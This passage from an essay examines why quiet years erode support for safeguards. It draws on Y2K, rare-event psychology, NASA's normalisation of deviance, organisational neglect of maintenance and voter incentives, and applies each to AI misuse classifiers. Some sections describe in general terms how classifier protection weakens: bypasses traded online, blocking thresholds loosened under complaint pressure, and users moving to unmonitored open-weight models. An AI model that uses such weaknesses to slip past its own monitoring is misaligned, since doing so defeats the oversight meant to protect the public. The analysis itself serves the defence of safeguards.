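Suppose the probability of a year without a successful attack is 0.95 if the threat is real and the safeguard works, since an attack might still get through, and 1 if there is no threat. After one such year, someone who started at even odds should put the probability that the threat is real at (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1), or about 49%. It would take 58 such years in a row to bring this below 5%. Each such year favors the absence of a threat by odds of only 20 to 19, so a person who decides after one or two that the danger was imaginary is relying on very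 weak evidence.

A third explanation is that the threat is real and the safeguard is useless, in which case the probability of a quiet year is only 0.3. The table starts by treating all three explanations as equally likely.

| Explanation | Chance of a quiet year | Starting belief | After one quiet year | After three quiet years | After a year with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat, working safeguard | 0.95 | 33% | 42% | 45% | 7% |
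| No threat | 1 | 33% | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Real threat, useless safeguard | 0.3 | 33% | 13% | 1% | 93% |

Three years without an attack nearly rule out a real threat with a useless safeguard, but they leave the other two explanations fairly close in likelihood. An attack would prove that the threat was real, but it would also favour a useless safeguard over a working one by 14 to 1. The event most likely to convince people of the danger would therefore also give them good reason to doubt the safeguard.

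How a quiet year should change someone's mind depends heavily on their starting beliefs. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to no threat, 45% to a real threat with a useless safeguard, and only 5% to a real threat with a working one. A single quiet year should raise their belief in no threat to 73%. Some people who dismiss the danger after a quiet spell may therefore be reasoning correctly from a low opinion of the safeguard. Changing their minds would require showing them that the safeguard works.

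The conclusion also depends on the 0.3. If an attack would happen about once in 50 years without a safeguard, the probability of a quiet year is 0.98 even when the safeguard is useless, and the probability of ten quiet years in a row is about 0.82. A quiet decade is then very weak evidence that the safeguard works.

### What else hides AI misuse

The worst kinds of AI misuse have left little direct evidence. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, there has been little real-world exposure to catastrophic risks, and the evidence comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert assessments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence for some other harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For crime and fraud, it finds many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

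Criminals rarely disclose their methods, and someone who receives a fluent scam email can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Outsiders therefore often depend on AI developers to report misuse. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* notes that Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches cites evidence of attackers using generative AI "as reported by the AI platforms themselves". Those companies want to look vigilant but not to make their products look dangerous, so it is hard to guess which way their reports might be skewed.

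Developers also have good reasons to keep the details private. A full account of how a developer caught one attacker would help the next one escape detection. Publishing the evidence would expose users' private conversations, including those of people the developer had wrongly suspected. And if the developer has agreed not to keep a business customer's data, there may be no conversation left to examine.

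The figures developers publish are mostly counts of their own actions. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025 but does not estimate how much harm the bans prevented. The count was about eight times higher in the next six months, which could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups.

### The year 2000 problem

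The year 2000 problem allows a better test of whether preparation prevented harm than most averted disasters do, because it had a fixed date and some countries prepared far more than others. A program that stored the year 2000 as "00" might treat it as 1900 and calculate that a new bill was a century overdue. To find such faults, programmers searched millions of lines of code and tested systems by setting their clocks forward.

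Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999) reported an official estimate that Y2K repairs cost $365 for every American citizen. Estimates of worldwide spending went as high as $500 billion.

Hundreds of Y2K problems still occurred. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists late Medicare payments, double-billed credit cards and a degraded spy satellite, but no serious disruption. The committee considered the spending justified, but warned that the full extent of the trouble might never be known because companies had no incentive to report faults they had already fixed. Official reports from 32 countries listed no incidents, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

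Some people later decided that the Y2K bug had been a hoax. The blogger Bowen quotes a columnist in *The Australian* who recalled the fears about hospital life support and aircraft navigation, and then "nothing" on New Year's Day. But by then Australia had spent an estimated A$12 billion on preparation.

Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist who had predicted in 1999 that little would go wrong, made a much better argument in *The Y2K scare*. He looked at places that had done little to prepare, where a serious threat should have caused obvious problems. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to stay away from the country around New Year, but Italy had no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had ignored the problem reopened in January with few difficulties. Many organisations, some of them poorly prepared, had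 also begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any critical system failing. Quiggin concluded that most of the money spent on preparation was wasted. He thought organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke, except in a few critical systems.

One reply was that the unprepared countries had fewer computers. Quiggin accepted that this explanation might hold for very poor countries, but thought it absurd for Italy. He added that countries relying on old software should have had the worst problems.

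A more convincing reply is that countries that started late could use the work of those that started early. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work between governments, reported that the cost of repairs fell from $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies later, as automated tools improved. Late starters could also reuse other people's test results. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had fixed the systems in their foreign branches, many organisations had set their clocks back, and others had switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby.

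Quiggin also answered this by asking why, if borrowing worked so well, Australia hadn't done the same. Perhaps it should have. But not every country could have waited for the others, because somebody had to write the tools and run the first tests. Italy did little while other countries did a great deal, so we can't tell from its experience what would have happened if every country had done as little.

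The comparison is stronger evidence against the later, more indiscriminate spending. Quiggin, who sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, recalls that the recommended checks included its microwave ovens. The Cooperation Center argued that countries' efforts had differed less than they seemed to. Yet its own index, which adjusts spending for the number of automated systems in each country, ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheaper late repairs could explain much of that gap, but probably not all of it.

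For AI, the nearest equivalent to Italy might be an open-weight model as capable as the guarded ones. If such a model circulated for a few years without incident, that would be stronger evidence against the danger than the same record for Fable 5. It would still be weaker evidence than it seemed if other safeguards, such as controls on the sale of dangerous materials, had helped prevent harm.

The clearest evidence about the size of the year 2000 threat came from tests done before New Year's Day. Forecasters had expected 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that about 0.001% would. Testing also found real faults. In a comment on *Y2K*, a retrospective by Quiggin, a software engineer recalled finding problems that would have affected a company providing pathology services for millions of patients.

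When Y2K programmers set a test system's clock forward and watched it fail, they came about as close as anyone can to seeing what would have happened without the repair. A record of these failures and their costs might have settled much of the argument over whether the work was worthwhile. Australia instead accounted for its Y2K programme in a 17-page report with no cost-benefit analysis, and Quiggin found almost no peer-reviewed research on the question. By the time people were arguing about it, programmers had already replaced much of the faulty code.

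## How people and organisations learn from uneventful experience

People often treat one or two quiet years as strong evidence that a danger was imaginary, although the evidence is weak. Psychologists have studied this tendency with simple gambles, where they know the true odds and can measure how far people's choices depart from them.

### Reading the odds and learning by trial

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered students in Haifa a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, losing 3.2 points on average. Some students read these odds. Others saw two unmarked buttons, pressed each as often as they liked to see its results, and then made one choice for real money. Nine of the 25 students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with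 18 of the 25 who learned by pressing buttons.

People generally choose as if a rare event were more likely than it is when they read the odds, and less likely than it is when they learn by trial. The gap between the two groups' choices is usually smaller than it was in Haifa. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) cites an average gap of 18.7 percentage points when one option is safe and the other risky, and 7 points when both are risky.

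Part of the explanation is that the button-pressers didn't press for long. Across six such problems, they typically stopped after about 15 presses, or roughly seven per button, and a 10% event doesn't appear in seven presses almost half the time. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw the big loss less often than the true odds implied took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the other 13. Those 12 may have reasoned well from a sample that happened to show too few losses.

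Bad luck can't explain why people keep taking a gamble after plenty of practice. In an experiment that Greg Barron and Ido Erev published in 2003, participants chose between the same two options 400 times and saw the result of each choice. They took the gamble in 60% of their choices, as Barron and Yechiam (2009) report in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*. At that rate, a typical participant would have lost 32 points about 24 times during the experiment.

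The leading explanation is that people choose as if they were consulting only a few of their past experiences. If an event has probability *p*, a sample of *k* experiences will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Erev shows in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that most samples of 13 or fewer will miss a 5% event. By the same formula, if an attack happens about once in 50 years, most stretches of 34 years or less won't contain one, so someone could follow the news closely for decades without hearing of an attack.

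It isn't clear why people use so few experiences. They may remember the latest ones best. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of a student's presses predicted the final choice 75% of the time, against 59% for the first half. But Erev reports that in experiments with repeated choices, a rare outcome influences people least about three rounds later and most after 11 to 16 rounds, which fading memory wouldn't produce. He thinks people look for past situations that resemble the present one and usually find only a few. This would work well if events followed patterns, but it works badly when they are random.

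Knowing the odds doesn't reliably protect people either. In another experiment Erev describes, participants read that they could lose 1 point for certain or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They split almost evenly at first, but after five rounds in which they saw the results, they chose the gamble 65% of the time.

People can overestimate a danger and ignore it at the same time. Barron and Yechiam had 24 students choose repeatedly between a sure loss and a gamble with the same average outcome. In the second half of the experiment, they also asked the students how likely the gamble was to lose 20 points on the next round. The students estimated 27% on average, but the loss had occurred in only about 16% of rounds. They still took the gamble 80% of the time. If AI users behave similarly, we can't use a survey showing that they fear AI-assisted attacks to predict whether they will tolerate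 a classifier that interrupts their work.

### When caution rarely pays

In the late 1990s, most people who bought a new car in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which made it less attractive to thieves. Within two weeks, most of them had stopped detaching the panel. Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021) recount the study in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions* and argue that owners behaved as if theft wouldn't happen to them. People decided to buy the radio once, while thinking about theft, but detaching the panel was a small daily nuisance that almost always turned out to have been unnecessary.

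Support for an AI safeguard might fade in the same way. A company could sincerely endorse monitoring when it signs a contract and resent it by the third week. The radio owners were at least protecting their own property, whereas most of the benefit of an AI safeguard goes to strangers.

Plonsky and colleagues also tested what happens in groups, where one person's recklessness endangers everyone. Four players repeatedly chose between two options and could see the odds. The reckless option won 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points the other 2%. The responsible option won nothing and was safe if all four players chose it, but if anyone was reckless, the responsible players ran the same 2% risk of losing 60 points. Everyone would have done best if all had been responsible, but players made the reckless choice 91% of the time.

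The researchers then added a third option, representing a health app that lets users skip a queue. It won 2 points 90% of the time and lost 19 the other 10%, so it lost a little on average and was always a worse bet than being responsible. It was still the most popular choice, at 62%, and reckless choices fell to 16%. An option that was usually convenient had drawn people away from danger despite being a poor bet. The researchers acknowledge that some players may simply have liked the 2 points, the biggest prize on offer.

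There was a similar result at a nursing home in Israel during the COVID-19 pandemic. Managers had repeatedly asked employees to use a contact-tracing app, and about 19% did on an average day. Then managers let app users enter through a much shorter queue, which saved them a few minutes a shift. Average daily use rose to about 74% and stayed high for the four weeks of observation. This was one workplace with no comparison group, but the rise was large and came soon after the change.

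Trusted access could give AI safeguards the same advantage. A biologist who verifies her identity and is then blocked less often in her daily work has a reason to like verification, even if she doesn't worry about biological weapons. Trusted access would do less for someone who is rarely blocked anyway.

### Heavier penalties can push people somewhere worse

If people ignore rare dangers, one response is to penalise risky behaviour every time. *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors* (Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) found that this works up to a point. Its 85 participants chose among a safe option, a moderately risky one with a 3% chance of an "accident" that lost them 20 points, and a very risky one with a 6% chance. The researchers penalised only the moderately risky option.

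| Penalty on moderate risk | Chose safe | Chose moderately risky | Chose very risky | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 0.4 points | 58% | 36% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 0.8 points | 63% | 14% | 23% | 1.8% |

The heavy penalty drove people away from the moderately risky option, but many of them switched to the very risky one. In rounds without an accident, the very risky option earned 1.5 points and the moderately risky one earned 2 minus the penalty. With a penalty of 0.4, the moderately risky option still earned more, at 1.6 points. A penalty of 0.8 cut that to 1.2, so participants usually saw the very risky option earn more, even though it was a very bad choice on average.

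People had more accidents under the heavy penalty than under the moderate one, but the difference between the heavy penalty and no penalty was too small to distinguish from chance. Everyone also played without a penalty first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A second experiment, with 161 people, again found more accidents under the heavy penalty than under the moderate one. It didn't test play without a penalty, so it can't show that heavy penalties are worse than none.

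For AI, the very risky option might be an open-weight model with no safeguards. If a guarded model keeps interrupting people over only slightly suspicious requests, some of them may move to a model that nobody monitors. Most would do no harm there, but the developer would lose customers who might have defended its safeguards. A few might later attempt something dangerous, and nobody would be able to notice the pattern and ban them.

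But the experiment doesn't show that strict safeguards backfire. Its participants risked only their own points, while a person who misuses AI mostly endangers others. And strict safeguards could still prevent harm if the unguarded model is much less capable.

People who misuse AI learn from experience too. A scammer who has sent 200 requests without trouble may not expect their own account to be banned. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* cites evidence that gentle punishments with a high chance of enforcement tend to work better than severe ones with a low chance. That would favour frequent small obstacles over occasional bans, but honest users complain about frequent obstacles.

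### How organisations run down their own protection

An organisation could in principle learn better than an individual, since it can keep records and employ people to think about rare events. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why it often doesn't, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked, in industries from car-making to telecommunications.

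In their model, output depends on how many hours people spend producing and on the capability of the process, which is how much each hour achieves. Capability builds slowly through maintenance, training and repairs to underlying faults, and decays without them. When output falls short of its target, managers can invest in capability, which takes months or years to raise output, or push people to work harder, which raises it at once.

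When people have no spare hours left, they make time by skipping maintenance and training. Output rises at first, because neglected machines don't break immediately. When the machines later break, output falls further behind and managers push harder, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The loop can also run in the other direction, with fewer breakdowns freeing time for more prevention, but starting it usually means accepting lower output or higher costs for a while.

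Managers who push workers to produce more tend to overestimate how well the pressure works. Suppose they demand six more hours of production per worker each week, and workers find two by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly skipping maintenance. The managers see all six hours and conclude that their staff had been slacking, so they overestimate the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. The skipped maintenance causes breakdowns months later, but nobody connects them with the pressure.

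Promotions then make the problem worse. A company that depends on last-minute rescues rewards the rescuers, who rise to senior posts and favour people like themselves. The article's title comes from a car company engineer's description of this pattern.

Some organisations do get out. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, workers and managers played a game that compressed years of maintenance decisions into a few hours. When the refinery began doing more preventive work, maintenance costs rose by 30% in six months, and the managers carried on because the game had led them to expect it. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. At the chemical company Du Pont, plants that adopted the programme cut direct maintenance costs by 20% on average, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. (The plants that adopted it may also have had keener managers.)

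Pumps fail often enough for the refinery to count the failures and check that prevention was working. An organisation guarding against rarer disasters has much less evidence to check. The organisational theorist Karl Weick wrote in 1987 that "reliability is a dynamic non-event". James Reason, in *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, explains that it is dynamic because people constantly make small adjustments to keep a system within safe limits, and a non-event because safe outcomes attract hardly any attention. An AI developer's security staff might find a new bypass, retrain a classifier within days to block it, and do the same again the next month. To everyone else, the safeguard would seem to be working by itself, and cutting the staff might look like an easy way to save money.

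### How NASA got used to warning signs

Long success can also make people reinterpret evidence of danger. In 1986 hot gas leaked past rubber seals called O-rings in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people aboard. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who compares the disaster with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in *System Effects*, calls what happened the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from expected performance.

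NASA's staff cared about safety and halted flights for faults they recognised as serious, such as a cracked fuel duct. But the O-ring evidence was confusing. Sometimes a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage occurred in conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. And when damage appeared often, it began to look like normal operation. After each safe return, people became a little more confident that the damage didn't matter. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

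The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. Even if every launch had carried a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 62%. But the run made caution harder to defend. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers warned about the cold before the launch but didn't have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe.

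Vaughan also blames the way NASA organised its safety work. The agency cut safety staff even as it flew more often, and its internal safety office got its money and authority from the organisation it was supposed to check. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent office with direct authority over safety. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and local safety teams still got their money from the programmes they oversaw. Insulating foam struck shuttles for years without destroying one, until it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

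The equivalent for an AI developer would be a known gap in its safeguards. If harmful requests get through for a year and no attack follows, staff may decide that the gap is harmless. They could be right, as Anthropic seems to have been about the bypass that Amazon's researchers found. But Anthropic had test results, which are much better evidence than a year without an attack.

### A safety team that counts complaints

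An invented example shows how these processes could combine. Suppose an AI company's safety team works 400 hours a week, half on complaints about wrongly blocked requests and half on testing for new ways around the company's classifier. After a launch, complaints double to 1,000 a week, and managers tell the team to halve them within a month. The team moves 150 hours from testing to complaints and raises the blocking threshold wherever users are angriest. Complaints fall to 500, and the managers conclude that a firm deadline was all the team needed. Meanwhile, people trade new bypasses online, and the harmful requests that get through rise from 5 a week to 15, but nobody at the company notices because the team now spends only 50 hours a week on testing.

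Neglect is harder to notice in an AI safeguard than in a factory. A plant manager who neglects maintenance eventually sees output fall, and output is the number he watches. A classifier that blocks less draws fewer complaints, so managers who track complaints see improvement even as the safeguard gets worse. They may learn of the problem only from a serious attack. The engineer who then closes the bypass will probably get the credit, although a colleague with more time might have found it earlier.

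Complaints can also lead to real improvement, as they seem to have done with Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier. A team that has to report missed harmful requests alongside complaints is more likely to notice if reducing one increases the other.

Some organisations look for trouble during quiet periods. *High-Reliability Health Care* describes workplaces where staff report small faults and close calls, and where nobody is reassured by months or years without an accident. Close calls are far more common than disasters, so they give an organisation a larger sample to study. NASA's experience suggests that collecting them isn't enough, since its engineers had many damaged O-rings to examine.

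### How far the experiments apply

Participants in laboratory experiments see the result of a choice within seconds, and many experiments also show them what the other option would have paid. When a classifier blocks a user, the user never sees what would have happened otherwise. Without that information, people might learn even less about the danger than the participants did, but none of these experiments tested that. The experiments also used tiny stakes. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* points out that researchers have mostly studied rare events and extreme ones separately, and an AI-assisted biological attack would be both.

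Almost nobody has experienced such an attack, so most people's beliefs about it come from descriptions. If the laboratory pattern holds outside the laboratory, someone who reads about the danger but never encounters a classifier might give the danger too much weight, while a programmer who is blocked every day might give it too little. Heavy users could then turn against safeguards while the wider public, including most voters, stays worried.

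Vivid events can quickly make people more cautious. In Barron and Yechiam's experiment, students took the gamble 77% of the time after a round without a loss but only 56% of the time right after a loss. Barron and Yechiam also found that people in Israel behaved more cautiously immediately after a suicide bombing, although they thought another one had become less likely.

A bad experience can also change how a whole country prepares. Hertwig and Wulff describe a reporter who woke in Seoul to news of a North Korean missile launch and found the hotel guests calmly eating breakfast. North Korea had carried out 147 missile tests since 1984, and South Koreans had grown used to them. Yet when COVID-19 arrived, South Korea responded faster and more forcefully than most countries. Many observers attributed this to people's memories of 2015, when the country bungled its response to an outbreak of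 MERS, another coronavirus, and there was panic.

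## Whether voters and markets reward prevention

After mishandling its response to MERS, South Korea's government had an obvious reason to prepare for the next epidemic. An official who funds prevention before anything has gone wrong takes a bigger political risk, because voters see the spending but may never see the benefit.

### What American voters rewarded

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They combined county results from the presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal disaster spending. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They checked whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, allowing for the county's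 usual leanings, the national mood in each election and the amount of damage.

Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points. The researchers estimated that each extra vote took $27,000 of relief spending, and they detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

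The neglected spending seems to have been very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness, or about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage over the next four-year election cycle, which is $7.37 for every dollar. Including later years, and allowing for interest and for flood walls wearing out, they put the total at about $15 per dollar. That figure is rough, with a margin of error that implies a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average, so the next dollar would probably prevent less damage if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

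The researchers also tested several explanations for why voters ignored preparedness. Voters might have credited the wrong president for slow projects, but projects that began and ended within one term won no more votes. Bigger projects didn't win votes either. The researchers could not test whether voters ignored preparedness because they can't see the damage that the spending prevented, which is the explanation that matters most for AI safeguards.

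One of their results suggests that invisibility isn't the whole explanation. Relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief to local governments for work such as clearing debris did not, even though anyone could see the cleared streets. People may reward money they receive more readily than benefits they can see. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we don't know whether voters would reward prevention spending that was paid directly to them.

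### How rational voters could punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed mathematically that fully rational voters could behave the same way. As Hartmann (2023) describes their model in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, voters see what a politician spends on prevention and relief, and whether a disaster happens. They don't know how likely the disaster was, or whether the politician is corrupt. A corrupt politician profits from prevention projects, and so wants them even when the public doesn't need them.

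In a simplified example with invented numbers, 20% of mayors are corrupt, and a town needs a new flood wall 30% of the time.

1. At first, honest mayors build a wall only when the town needs one, and corrupt mayors always build. Out of 100 mayors, 24 honest ones and 20 corrupt ones build.
2. A voter who sees a wall going up should therefore think the mayor has a 45% chance of being corrupt. An unknown challenger has a 20% chance, so the voter prefers the challenger.
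3. An honest mayor who foresees this, and badly wants another term, doesn't build the wall even when the town needs it.
4. Now only corrupt mayors build, which makes a wall even stronger evidence of corruption. Corrupt mayors also stop building if they value another term enough.

No mayor builds, so voters learn nothing about any of them and re-elect almost all of them. Voters know they are getting too little prevention. They might do better by promising in advance to re-elect mayors who build, but on election day they would still rather replace a mayor who had built, because that mayor is 45% likely to be corrupt.

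Hidden benefits don't always discourage prevention, though. Fishman and Klunover's *To Act or not to Act?* (2020) models politicians who differ in competence instead of honesty. A competent politician knows the true probability of a disaster, *p*, while an incompetent one knows only the average. If a politician pays for prevention, there is a probability *y* that nobody ever finds out whether it was necessary.

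Suppose voters judge an official only on whether her decision looks right by election day. Let *p* be the probability of disaster if she does nothing, and *y* the probability that, if she acts, voters don't learn by then whether the threat was real. If she does nothing, she is re-elected unless the disaster happens, so her chance is 1 − *p*. If she acts, she is re-elected when the truth stays hidden or comes out and shows the threat was real, so her chance is *y* + (1 − *y*)*p*. Acting gives her the better chance when *p* is above (1 − *y*)/(2 − *y*). If the truth always comes out, she acts only when a disaster is more likely than not. If it stays hidden 80% of the time, she acts whenever the probability of disaster is above about 17%.

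Secrecy helps the politician because voters know that competent politicians act when the danger is high, so they take her spending as a sign that it was. In Gailmard and Patty's model, by contrast, voters take the same spending as a sign of corruption. People's assumptions may therefore matter more than their inability to check. Dean Ball worried that Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 made AI safety look like a cover for monopoly, and someone who believes it is one will count each new safeguard against the company.

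Fishman and Klunover also considered more sophisticated voters, who infer a politician's competence from her decisions, and found that these voters get worse policy. An incompetent politician knows only the average threat, so she always makes the same choice, and anyone who makes that choice looks slightly less competent than a challenger. In the only stable outcomes, either every politician acts or none does, and the competent ones ignore what they know.

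Hartmann tested voters' expectations in southern Malawi, where severe floods occur almost every year. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary parliamentary candidates who had handled a flood differently. They rewarded relief efforts more than preparedness efforts. But when Hartmann told them that the preparations had worked, they valued preparedness about as much as successful relief. This fits the idea that voters doubt whether prevention works, though Hartmann found no evidence that corruption explained their doubts. Participants also became more willing to reward preparedness after repeatedly seeing it succeed, but real voters are seldom told when it does.

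### What people say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short point out in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that Healy and Malhotra measured votes but didn't ask people what they thought of prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, using quotas and weighting to make the non-random samples resemble the population. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should prioritise prevention and 20% said it should prioritise relief. Most Trump voters and most people with low trust in government also chose prevention.

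People may give a survey the answer that makes them look sensible, so the researchers checked in several ways. Before the survey mentioned prevention, 30% of respondents brought it up in their own words, nearly as many as the 33% who brought up relief. Respondents preferred prevention after reading ten arguments for relief and nine for prevention. When they were warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, support for spending more on prevention was just short of a majority in some of the most sceptical groups, but still higher than those groups' support for relief.

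The researchers then described an imaginary governor who was seeking re-election after raising taxes and cutting other programmes to spend more on disasters. When the money went to prevention, the share of people who would "definitely vote for" the governor was 9.9 percentage points higher than for a governor who hadn't increased disaster spending. When it went to relief, the difference was only 1.5 points.

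They also looked at real votes and found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 devoted entirely to disaster preparedness. Legislatures put 11 of these before voters at general elections, and nine (82%) passed, compared with 75% of all measures put to voters in this way over a similar period. With so few cases, one more defeat would have cut the 82% to 73%.

Some of these votes also followed disasters, when support may have been unusually high. California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and flood walls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. (The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that probably doesn't explain such a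 large drop.)

### Popular prevention that wins no votes

People could favour prevention and still fail to reward it if they rarely learn who provided it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what the imaginary governor had done, and a ballot measure describes the project to everyone who votes on it. But a president who pays for a flood wall in Iowa might get only a paragraph in a local newspaper, whereas a farmer who receives a relief payment certainly knows about it.

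Project Impact offers some support for this explanation. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and worked closely with their businesses and local leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in counties with a grant than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the chosen places could have differed from others in many ways.

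Politicians may also misread the public. In a 2022 study, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told people how much their state spent on disaster preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that respondents, on average, thought both amounts should be about six times higher. State legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. Legislators do respond to what they think voters want, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

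This mistake could sustain itself. A legislator who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to publicise it. Voters then don't hear about it and don't reward it, which seems to confirm the legislator's expectation. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) quotes Short's advice that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would prevent.

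The best explanation of the evidence seems to be that voters like prevention but seldom hear about it, though this probably isn't complete. People taking a survey know almost nothing about a governor except her record on prevention, while voters in a real election also consider the economy and many other issues. The research also didn't test measures that interrupt people's own work. Someone who gladly pays a little more tax for a levee might still be furious when a classifier stops an overnight job.

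Publicity about AI safeguards, unlike publicity about levees, is skewed toward criticism because blocked users know whom to blame, while the intended victims don't know they were protected. A survey could find strong support for safeguards even as the companies and politicians behind them get mostly complaints.

### Who organises over AI safeguards

A small group can also weaken a safeguard that most people support. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 companies $10 million each and saves 100 million people an average of $5 each. The public gains $500 million, which is more than the $200 million the companies lose. Any of the companies would spend $1 million on lobbyists to get rid of the safeguard, but hardly anyone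 would give up an afternoon to defend $5, especially since they would get it anyway if other people defended the safeguard.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson used this idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) to predict how different policies fare. When a policy burdens a few people and benefits many, the opponents organise and the beneficiaries mostly don't. Such a policy usually needs what Wilson called an entrepreneur, someone who takes up the public's cause, as Ralph Nader did for car safety. When the burdens and benefits both fall on small groups, those groups fight over the policy. When both are spread across many people, public opinion matters more.

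A classifier that blocks biology questions is an example of a safeguard that burdens a few people and benefits many. Biologists and drug companies know what they are losing, but nobody can identify the people who would die in an attack that the classifier prevents. Monitoring burdens every user, but businesses, which had more to lose, got Anthropic to offer an alternative to its 30-day storage rule.

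Cybersecurity safeguards are likely to have better-organised supporters, because banks and software companies are obvious targets for attackers and already employ lobbyists. But these companies also employ security researchers whose work the safeguards block, so they may both support and oppose them.

AI companies are the best-funded organised interest. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects them to oppose government restraints on AI development, as they already lobby against regulation, and cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI and is one of the organised groups on the other side. Such groups act as Wilson's entrepreneurs. They rely on donors and staff who care about the cause, because the people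 they hope to protect won't fund them.

The companies' interests are more mixed than Barnett's account suggests. A developer that imposes a safeguard bears some of the cost itself, and may favour a law that makes its competitors do the same. A large developer might welcome an expensive rule because smaller competitors can't afford it. The public therefore has reason for the kind of suspicion that Gailmard and Patty describe, because a rule that protects market share can look very similar to one that protects people.

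Victims can be powerful advocates. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge led to lawsuits against OpenAI, and a bereaved family can get the attention of a politician who would never read a safety report. But the people a safeguard has saved can't campaign for it like this. Victims therefore tend to organise around failures, and may push for new safeguards more often than they defend existing ones.

Organised opposition could weaken safeguards even if the public never concluded that the danger was imaginary. A reader commenting on the blog post *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention* cites gun control and health insurance as areas where American policy departs from public opinion, and says political economists usually attribute this to better-organised interests. The reader also asks whether the groups that lose from disaster preparedness are regularly the more powerful ones. The same doubt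 applies to AI safeguards, because biologists whose work is blocked by them have a clear grievance but may have much less influence than a large technology company.

### What customers will pay for

Customers who dislike a safeguard can switch to a less restrictive model without lobbying anyone, and switching may take only a few minutes. Suppose two AI developers each earn $500 million a year, and either could take $50 million of business from the other by relaxing its safeguards. If one developer expects the extra misuse to cost it less than $50 million in lawsuits, fines and lost reputation, it can profit by relaxing them. The other then relaxes its own to win its customers back. Both end up earning $500 million again, but with weaker safeguards, and strangers suffer the extra harm. A law that bound both developers would remove this incentive, unless customers could move to an open-weight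 model.

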